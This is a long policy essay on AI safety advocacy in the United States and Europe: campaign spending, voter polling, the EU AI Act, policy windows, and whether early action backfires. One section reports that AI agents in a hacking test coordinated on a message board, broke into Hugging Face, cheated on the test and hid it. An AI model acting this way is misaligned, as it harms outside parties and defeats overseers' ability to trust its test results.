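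Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher was the favourite and had 10 million dollars of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda on AI as Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that they lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not a neutral source, and the 15 to 19 million dollars spent in Bores's favour could explain the rise just as well.

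Public First thus spent about a quarter of its election money on a candidate who lost to someone with similar views. Its opponents may have gained little more. Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, but it doesn't seem to have scared many of them. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law, both won seats in Congress. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for him.

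Leading the Future also lost some donors because of the primary. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of 25 million dollars after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. It is too soon to know whether these departures matter, since the Global Climate Coalition kept its campaign going for more than a decade. A group that wants Congress to do nothing also has the easier task because it only has to stop a bill at one stage, so Leading the Future could lose most of its arguments with voters and still get what its donors want from the Senate.

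### What voters think

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more worried. The table uses data from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) to show the share of Americans in each party, including people who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
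|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

The partisan gap in concern about AI is half as wide as it was in 2021, but that doesn't necessarily mean less polarization, because the gap now runs in the same direction as the disagreement between party leaders. Most of the change came from the most committed members of each party. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have barely moved. The gap could still widen, as the partisan gap on climate change did after starting small.

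Democratic and Republican voters still agree on much about AI. In an October survey by the progressive pollster Navigator Research, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

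The public does not yet clearly trust one party over the other on AI. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 32% of respondents trusted Democrats on the issue, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, and 44% trusted neither or weren't sure. On immigration, only 20% trusted neither or weren't sure. A New York Times/Siena poll the month before had given Republicans a small edge on AI, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Public opinion is probably not settled, since the two polls differ this much and were taken only a few weeks apart.

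AI has also become more important to voters. In December 2025, 7% of respondents to Navigator's poll put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the figure was 21%, about level with crime and taxes but far below the cost of living, at 61%.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 65% of that group voted Democratic. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give the split as 23% crucial and 33% major. The Democratic lead in this group is weak evidence that AI won seats for Democrats, because they had an edge on every issue except immigration in the same poll (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Nearly 9 in 10 voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor (The Standard, *Top takeaways from the US midterm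 elections*). Most large groups of worried voters would have leaned Democratic that year.

A survey of 1,000 adults from August provides slightly better evidence. People who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. This is still only an association. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but mostly voted Republican anyway.

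The August survey is more useful as evidence of motives. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that when people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. In November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction, but none of these measures makes powerful models safer.

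Ball and Leicht had expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out the safety advocates' concerns. They seem to have been right that other issues would do this, although data centres were a large part of the reason. Advocates now have a large and angry public on their side, but new members of Congress who campaigned on electricity costs may want to spend 2027 on those rather than on the advocates' concerns.

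### Europe's earlier start

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft banned a few uses of AI and placed heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. It had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that safety advocates now worry about most. Governments and members of the European Parliament added such rules to the draft in 2022 and 2023.

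Industry fought the additions, and more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter against the Parliament's version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should mostly regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two of the three countries had promising young AI companies to protect, and one of those companies, France's Mistral, had lobbied hard. Negotiators still agreed in December on binding duties, with stricter ones for the riskiest models. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

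The opposition continued after the law passed. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. In July the heads of several dozen European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, then in November proposed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states accepted those dates in May 2026. One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which supports the view that this part of the law came too early.

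The rules on general-purpose models have lasted better, taking effect on schedule in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Four months later, it is too early to judge how firmly it will use that power.

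The parts of the Act that politicians delayed resemble the Colorado law that the state's governor replaced. Both were early, and both placed duties on many businesses that use AI for ordinary decisions. The EU rules that survived, like those in California, New York and Illinois, apply to a few very rich developers and mostly require what the careful ones already do. Connecticut's new law is an exception, since it is broad but recent. Still, the number of companies a law burdens seems a better guide to its survival than the date it passed.

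Passing the AI Act early gave European advocates one clear advantage. By 2025 European leaders were preoccupied with competing against America and China, and they probably would not have adopted the Act then. Since it was already law, its opponents needed a majority just to delay part of it, whereas a single veto had been enough to stop SB 1047 in California.

### What earlier spending could have changed

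The record since 2023 only partly supports the warning about hardened positions. Opponents did become organised and well funded, and the White House did try to stop both Republican and Democratic states from legislating. But the first three state safety laws all came after Leading the Future's launch, and the most recent is the strongest. One reason they passed is that AI systems became more alarming. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which strengthened the advocates' argument more than advertising could. Without an organised opposition, the same events might have produced stronger laws.

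More money before 2023 probably would not have produced a federal law. Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan only four months after the first hearing, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the main obstacle. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which has had far more organised support than AI legislation.

SB 1047 is a better candidate, because one governor made the final decision. If he had signed it, outside audits of the largest developers would have begun in January 2026 instead of 2028. Suppose, for illustration, that another 5 million dollars of campaigning in 2024 would have raised the chance of his signature by 10 percentage points. The expected gain would have been a tenth of two years, or about ten weeks of audits, for a third of what Public First later spent on Bores. The audits would have taken place in 2026 and 2027, which may be among the most important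 years based on the November forecasts. But the law could also have prompted the founding of Leading the Future a year sooner, or helped the moratorium pass the Senate.

SB 1047 was useful even though it failed. When Newsom vetoed it, he asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended the kind of transparency rules that became SB 53. Wiener had spent two years learning which provisions the companies would accept, and he will take that experience to Washington in January.

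Election money, by contrast, could come late. Public First started in 2025, and by November 2026 it had outspent a rival that began with more than 100 million dollars. Its most useful recipients were legislators such as Wiener and Rutinel, who had already written AI laws. No donor could have created that record in an election year. A donor in 2022 would have done better to pay for policy staff who help state legislators draft bills than to save for a super PAC.

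The most harmful delay was in Congress, and it had little to do with hardening. President Biden would probably have signed a moderate safety law if Congress had sent him one before January 2025. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, can veto bills until January 2029, and in March Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will match the best human experts by then at 28%.

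## Timing a policy campaign

Advocates have to decide what to do in 2027 even though a veto is possible. Congress tends to pass major laws in short periods when several conditions coincide, and most of the useful work happens before those periods begin.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied these periods in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem, often because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, and the proposals that survive are usually workable, affordable and acceptable to those who would vote on them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from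 interest groups.

A *policy window* opens when a crisis or a change of government lets someone join the streams, by attaching a ready proposal to a problem people now care about while there are enough votes to pass it. The window can close because attention moves on, supporters lose their posts, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or nobody has a proposal ready. Some windows are predictable, since elections and expiring laws have dates. Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because people often can't tell how long a window will last until it has closed.

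The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, applies this account to AI and argues that advocates should "pre-position" their proposals before a crisis. They need a text short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny. They also need the trust of congressional staff, who do much of the drafting and whose advice members tend to take before that of outside experts. Advocates should also have a sponsor on the right committee and a coalition that has already agreed what to ask for. They should start by building trust, because that takes the longest, often years, whereas a donor can pay for a draft bill at short notice.

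### Three laws passed after crises

The historical evidence in gabsherm's essay consists of three American laws. They support the argument, though less neatly than the essay suggests.

The first is the bank bailout of 2008. In April of that year two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a ten-page contingency plan for buying bad mortgage assets from banks. The Treasury wrote a three-page bill in September, just before sending it to Congress. The claim by gabsherm that the bailout grew out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had written months before the crisis merges these two documents. The House voted down a much longer version of the bill on 29 September, and President Bush signed a revised one four days later. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to buy shares in the banks instead, an alternative listed in the April plan. The early work seems to have helped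 mainly because officials had already thought through several options.

Having a proposal ready before a crisis helps it pass, whether or not it is a good one. President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the law included some wiretapping powers that Congress had left out of a terrorism law in 1996. Many of the new surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent. Civil liberties groups still regard the law as a mistake made in haste.

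The third law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. A federal commission recommended such a law in March 2020, nine months before the public learned that hackers had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. Congress did not pass it until March 2022, after a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline and Russia had invaded Ukraine. The commission also had four sitting members of Congress to promote its ideas.

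As gabsherm acknowledges, all three laws came out of relationships inside government, so they are weak evidence about what outside advocates can do. They are also all successes, and a popular proposal can fail even after a crisis. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed wider background checks on gun buyers, which most voters supported. The proposal got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60.

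### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents through a test of their hacking skills. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that roughly 1,200 of the agents joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

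Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The first political reaction was mild. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that most people were treating the incident as a mistake to learn from that required no new laws. On 31 July dozens of public interest groups asked Congress to investigate. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* noted that Republican leaders might not be inclined to act on advice from liberal-leaning organisations.

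Attention peaked in September. By then Anthropic and Meta had reported similar breaches, journalists had found other websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate, and two researchers had warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). The next day, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

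The main negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. They also discussed blocking some state laws. On 14 September Trump suggested he would not sign new rules. The day before, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

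*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on 16 September, called the window before the midterm elections "essentially shut". The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). OpenAI's admission came 57 days before the first report, and Congress was on its summer break for much of that time. A donor who began looking for policy staff in late July would probably still have been interviewing them when the window closed.

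| Response | Date in 2026 | Did a proposal exist before the incident? | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing and incident reports | 21 July | Almost certainly | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Yes, in a draft from 4 June | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Probably | In committee |
| Hawley's inquiry and hearing | 9 and 30 September | No | One hearing held |
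| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | September | Partly, in a bill from 2023 | No law |

The proposals that reached Congress first mostly predated the break-in. Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI took responsibility, so he must have been working on it already. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the FRONTIER Act to a broader draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released seven weeks earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that this draft already required safety plans and an independent audit every six months. The draft also proposed 300 million dollars for the government's AI testing centre, and Obernolte later cited the break-in as a reason to give the centre more resources.

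Preparation also helped at least one outside group. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license competing private organisations to check developers' safety measures. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed and promoted that model, though it has an interest in claiming credit.

The Kill Switch Act shows why advocates have to check a prepared text against the event they cite for it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the July break-in as a reason for it. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors had probably written much of the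 text with a different kind of accident in mind.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem and several proposals were in place by September, but the politics were not. The new Congress that meets on 3 January 2027 offers a predictable window. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly to incidents, as Lau and colleagues report, so it is an obvious group for advocates to brief beforehand.

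### More research or more advocacy

If Congress had bills but lacked the votes to pass them, the field may need more advocates. In 2025 the director of a Washington advocacy group counted the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Making the two groups equal without hiring anyone would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy.

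People who want this shift argue that good measures already exist and that political will is the bottleneck. One example they give is requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended this for years, but American law still doesn't require it. They also argue that few policymakers have heard the case. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, according to one tally. An advocate who runs a think tank estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had never had a conversation about the gravest risks. Companies, meanwhile, have plenty of access. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

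Others doubt that the known measures are enough. Future systems may keep learning after release, which would make many of today's tests unreliable, and an advocate who has used up her influence on a law requiring those tests may not get a second one. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks governments eager to act are likely to lock in bad rules. Some officials have already heard the argument about very powerful AI and rejected it, so further briefings may not persuade them.

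One rating of companies' safety practices gives both sides some support. The best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice used by any of its competitors would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without new research, but even combining all current good practices would leave them well short of 100%.

Supporters of advocacy reply that incident reports and outside tests would show whether current methods are failing, and that companies have little reason to publish such evidence voluntarily. This is a good argument for laws that require reporting and testing, but a much weaker one for laws that set a technical standard, because the wrong standard could last for years.

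Timing is another argument for advocacy. AI systems already do some safety research cheaply, but they can't yet earn a committee chair's trust, so a field that expects plenty of AI labour in 2029 should move more of its people into advocacy now. Much of the evidence for this shift comes from advocates who would benefit from it, and the ratio doesn't show what one more researcher or advocate would achieve. Even so, several bills existed in September 2026 and none had passed, which suggests that another advocate in Washington would now do more good than another policy researcher, unless that researcher could find a gap like the one in the Kill Switch Act before a crisis.

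### Quiet briefing or a public campaign

Quiet briefing suits a subject that few legislators have studied. They can ask basic questions without taking a side in public, so their positions are less likely to harden. But briefing is slow. Ten-minute doorstep conversations are among the best-tested ways to change minds, and one study found that they shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single meeting with a busy official probably does no better, so an advocate should plan for repeated visits, ideally by several people who don't all work for the same group.

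Briefing policymakers has failed if a year of friendly meetings produces no sponsor. It can also produce agreement too vague to be useful. About ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because the organisations feared officials would dismiss the whole letter if it did.

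A public campaign works best when legislators expect to lose votes over the issue and voters have a particular bill to ask about. It may fail because few people join. About 300 people attended the largest protest that the campaign group PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026. A campaign may also fail because many people join but want something else, as with data centres in the midterms.

It usually makes sense to brief legislators first and go public when a bill is close to a vote. In December 2026 it is too late to keep AI out of the news, but many newly elected members are still hiring staff and have not yet had to vote on AI. An advocate should spend the first months of 2027 briefing them and save most of her campaign budget for a committee or floor vote.

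### A narrow bill now or a broad one later

A narrow bill has fewer opponents and goes to fewer committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it into 11. The bills assigned to the science committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

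A bill with a simple aim can still be too broad. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, partly because it might apply to search engines and medical software. Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks, because another study could cause more delay.

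The case for waiting is that the next Congress may accept stronger terms. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern says that Democrats could hold out for them. She also expects less industry resistance to a federal bill modelled on the New York and Illinois laws, because OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape those laws.

After passing a narrow law, legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem and be less likely to pass a broad one. Suppose a broad law would be worth 100 and has a 20% chance of passing next year, but passing a narrow law now would cut that chance to 5%. Waiting has an expected value of 20. If the narrow law is worth 30, the broad law would add another 70, so accepting the narrow law has an expected value of 30 + 0.05 × 70, or 33.5. If the narrow law is worth only 10, accepting it has an expected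 value of 14.5, and the advocate should wait. The two choices are equal when the narrow law is worth about 16.

A law that required outside evaluations and incident reports would probably pass this test easily. A law that required an off switch but excluded evaluations might fail it, and a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws would fail it. Waiting has failed if the advocate turns down a bill that would have passed the test and the session ends with no law.

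### Sponsors from both parties or speed with one

Sponsors from both parties make a law easier to pass and harder to repeal. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate for most bills. Only one party backed President Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it. Some advocates think the order also made Republicans warier of AI safety, which had been fairly neutral politically until then, though others consider Republican opposition shallow.

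Seeking support from both parties causes delay. The Senate talks went from a possible bill to a stalemate in under three weeks, and each side can use negotiations to avoid a vote. A bipartisan effort is failing when its sponsors keep weakening the text without gaining new supporters.

Moving with one party makes most sense for action that needs only a majority. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help. Sam Altman declined to appear at Hawley's September hearing, and a chair willing to issue a subpoena could make such refusals harder. State legislatures under one party's control can also act quickly. A federal bill rushed forward with only Democratic support is likely to be blocked by a Republican filibuster or a veto, and to tie AI safety more closely to the Democrats.

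Trahan may soon have to choose between keeping Obernolte as a partner and keeping her stronger terms. An advocate could encourage her to publish the stronger version as a starting point, while asking Obernolte which audit and reporting rules he would still support. If he rejects all of them, Trahan would lose little by going ahead without him.

### Messages that raise concern and messages that prompt action

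Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. Their experiments involved about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom instead read headlines about immediate harms or about benefits. Advocates have long worried that talk of human extinction would distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

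This removes one reason for keeping quiet, but people who are concerned may still not act. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven harms tested. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The index only compares messages, so the scores don't mean that a message about environmental harm would recruit seven times as many people as one about extinction. Americans may also respond differently.

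Both experiments measured reactions soon after people had read something. If later messages tend to outweigh earlier ones, as Chong and Druckman found, an alarm raised in 2024 may have had little effect on voters by 2026 unless someone kept repeating it. Early warnings may still affect how people understand a later event. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, argues that an incident changes people's minds only if they already believe that such an event would show that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The mild reaction in July 2026 fits her account, because many people had heard of hacking but few clearly understood why it mattered that the agents had hidden their cheating.

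An advocate can therefore talk about loss of control early and plainly, particularly to officials and journalists, who will have to explain the next incident. When she wants the public to write letters or vote, she should probably start with a harm that already angers people, provided the remedy also addresses loss of control. Concern about chatbots' effects on children, for example, could win support for outside testing and incident reports that would also apply to dangerous agents. Anger about electricity bills is harder to use this way, as the ballot measures on data centres showed.

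## Checking whether early action could do harm

Some early actions can leave people less safe than if nobody had acted, which is worse than wasting part of a campaign budget on the wrong message. The most serious accusation of this kind is that people who feared advanced AI helped bring it about sooner.

### AI companies founded out of concern about AI

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI in December. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. They had left over concerns about governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

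In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the partnership mattered more than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. It also found planning ten years ahead very hard, and expected a close relationship with a leading developer to be more useful than any single line of research. Its published reasons leave out the possibility that the grant would speed up AI.

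Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI benefited mainly from the validation of having a leading funder of safety work vouch for it.

A person close to the grant later went back through messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. This person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway, and would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm a little sooner. A critic replied that research on new models depends partly on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at a million dollars a draw, with a 1% chance of a winner each time. If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded 100 draws, the 30 more funded by the grant would have raised its chance of at least one breakthrough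 from 63% to 73%. If it could easily have found the money elsewhere, the grant would have made almost no difference.

The benefits are harder to check, partly because board members can't discuss much of what they did. The clearest public test of the board's power came in November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, when four directors, including former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to resign, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

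People who defend working at the frontier say someone less careful would otherwise build the same systems. They can point to Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which eleven other companies later imitated. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that it was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that earlier resignations had not drawn this kind of public agreement from key staff who stayed.

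Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Bengio (2026) made a similar argument in October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepted that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough. Bengio isn't a neutral judge, because he was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI.

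People can always justify founding one more AI company by pointing to a less careful rival. Altman made this argument about Google, and people at Anthropic now make it about everyone else. METR's strongest evidence of faster AI progress comes from Anthropic. The newer companies probably brought dangerous AI closer, though nobody can say by how much, because Google might have built similar systems a little later. Some of the companies' benefits also depended on promises they could drop, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

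### Safety research that also improves products

A donor with 10 million dollars can still fund research that makes AI easier to sell, even though that sum can't buy a seat on the board of a leading AI company today. The best-known example of such research is training on human feedback.

Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017. Most researchers he talked to at the time thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted a working version because more ambitious methods, such as debate, use many of the same parts, and because researchers can learn more about how a method fails once they have built it.

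Critics say the main effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was to make chatbots profitable. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought the free and simple chat interface mattered more, and that people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had reportedly launched without RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless.

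Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, which would raise the estimate to 3 to 10 weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

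Christiano thought losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working on safety. He is right if the field grows in response to AI progress, since faster progress then also brings in researchers sooner. If people join at a rate that has little to do with AI progress, the week is lost from the end of the available time, when many more people are working on safety.

Another commenter argued that the safety researchers either achieved little, because companies would have developed the technique anyway, or sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way has both harms and benefits, which people have to compare. The estimates are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but a delay of weeks seems acceptable in exchange for a method that researchers still build on, unless the effect on the race was large. A donor considering similar research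 should first ask how soon companies would do it without her. If they would do it within a few months, her grant will do little good or harm.

### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, objected strongly to both.

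*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that critics called the risks speculative, said the warnings drew attention away from harm already happening, and suspected companies of trying to avoid regulation. One critic, Joanna Bryson, thought the extinction statement was really an attempt to slow or distort the EU's AI Act.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes older grievances on both sides. Some ethics researchers had lost their jobs for raising concerns, often at companies that later invested heavily in alignment. People worried about uncontrollable AI said that others mocked them instead of answering their arguments. When safety researchers at ethics conferences bluntly asked people why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI, the questions came across as an interrogation. The main real disagreement was over how likely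 AI is to escape human control. Both groups thought that technology companies rarely took responsibility seriously and that competition made things worse.

Both works are commentaries, so they describe the quarrel but don't measure how many people took part. They also don't show that talk of extinction caused it. The letter exposed an existing conflict, and researchers had been looking for common ground since at least 2019.

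Defenders of the letter can say that its first questions were about propaganda and lost jobs, and that Hoes and Gilardi found no sign in their experiments that warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. This answers only part of the complaint, because the experiments measured ordinary readers' opinions. Ethics researchers were also worried about money and access to officials, which are more limited than public concern.

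Sætra and Danaher suggested that both groups use ordinary risk management, in which a company deals with likely small harms and unlikely large ones at the same time. They doubted this would satisfy critics who saw talk of extinction as cover for another agenda, but thought even those critics might accept a limited alliance on shared aims such as audits.

By 2026 there were signs of such an alliance. Public interest groups asked Congress to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, a case of AI agents acting out of control. EPIC, a civil liberties group, was defending state AI laws and complaining about the loss of testing requirements. People can cooperate on particular bills without agreeing about extinction, so the split has probably narrowed more in politics than in research. Advocates can encourage such cooperation by asking for outside audits that test for discrimination as well as dangerous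 abilities.

### When a predicted date passes

People who warn about a particular year may lose their audience if the year passes quietly. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published their scenario, *AI 2027*, in April of that year. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. They added a prominent note about this in November 2025, after many readers took the title as a firm prediction. One of them has since said that they should have made their uncertainty clearer or, when Kokotajlo's median changed to 2028, moved the story to a later year.

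The forecast then seemed to fail, and later to recover. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. They had expected a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, and the best system reached 74.5%. But OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

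The press did not treat the later dates as discrediting. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the change in April and told business readers that disruption was already under way regardless. But a couple of articles are weak evidence about public trust, which will be tested more directly if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher. Even on the group's November forecast, an advocate who repeats only the year has about a 50% chance of looking foolish.

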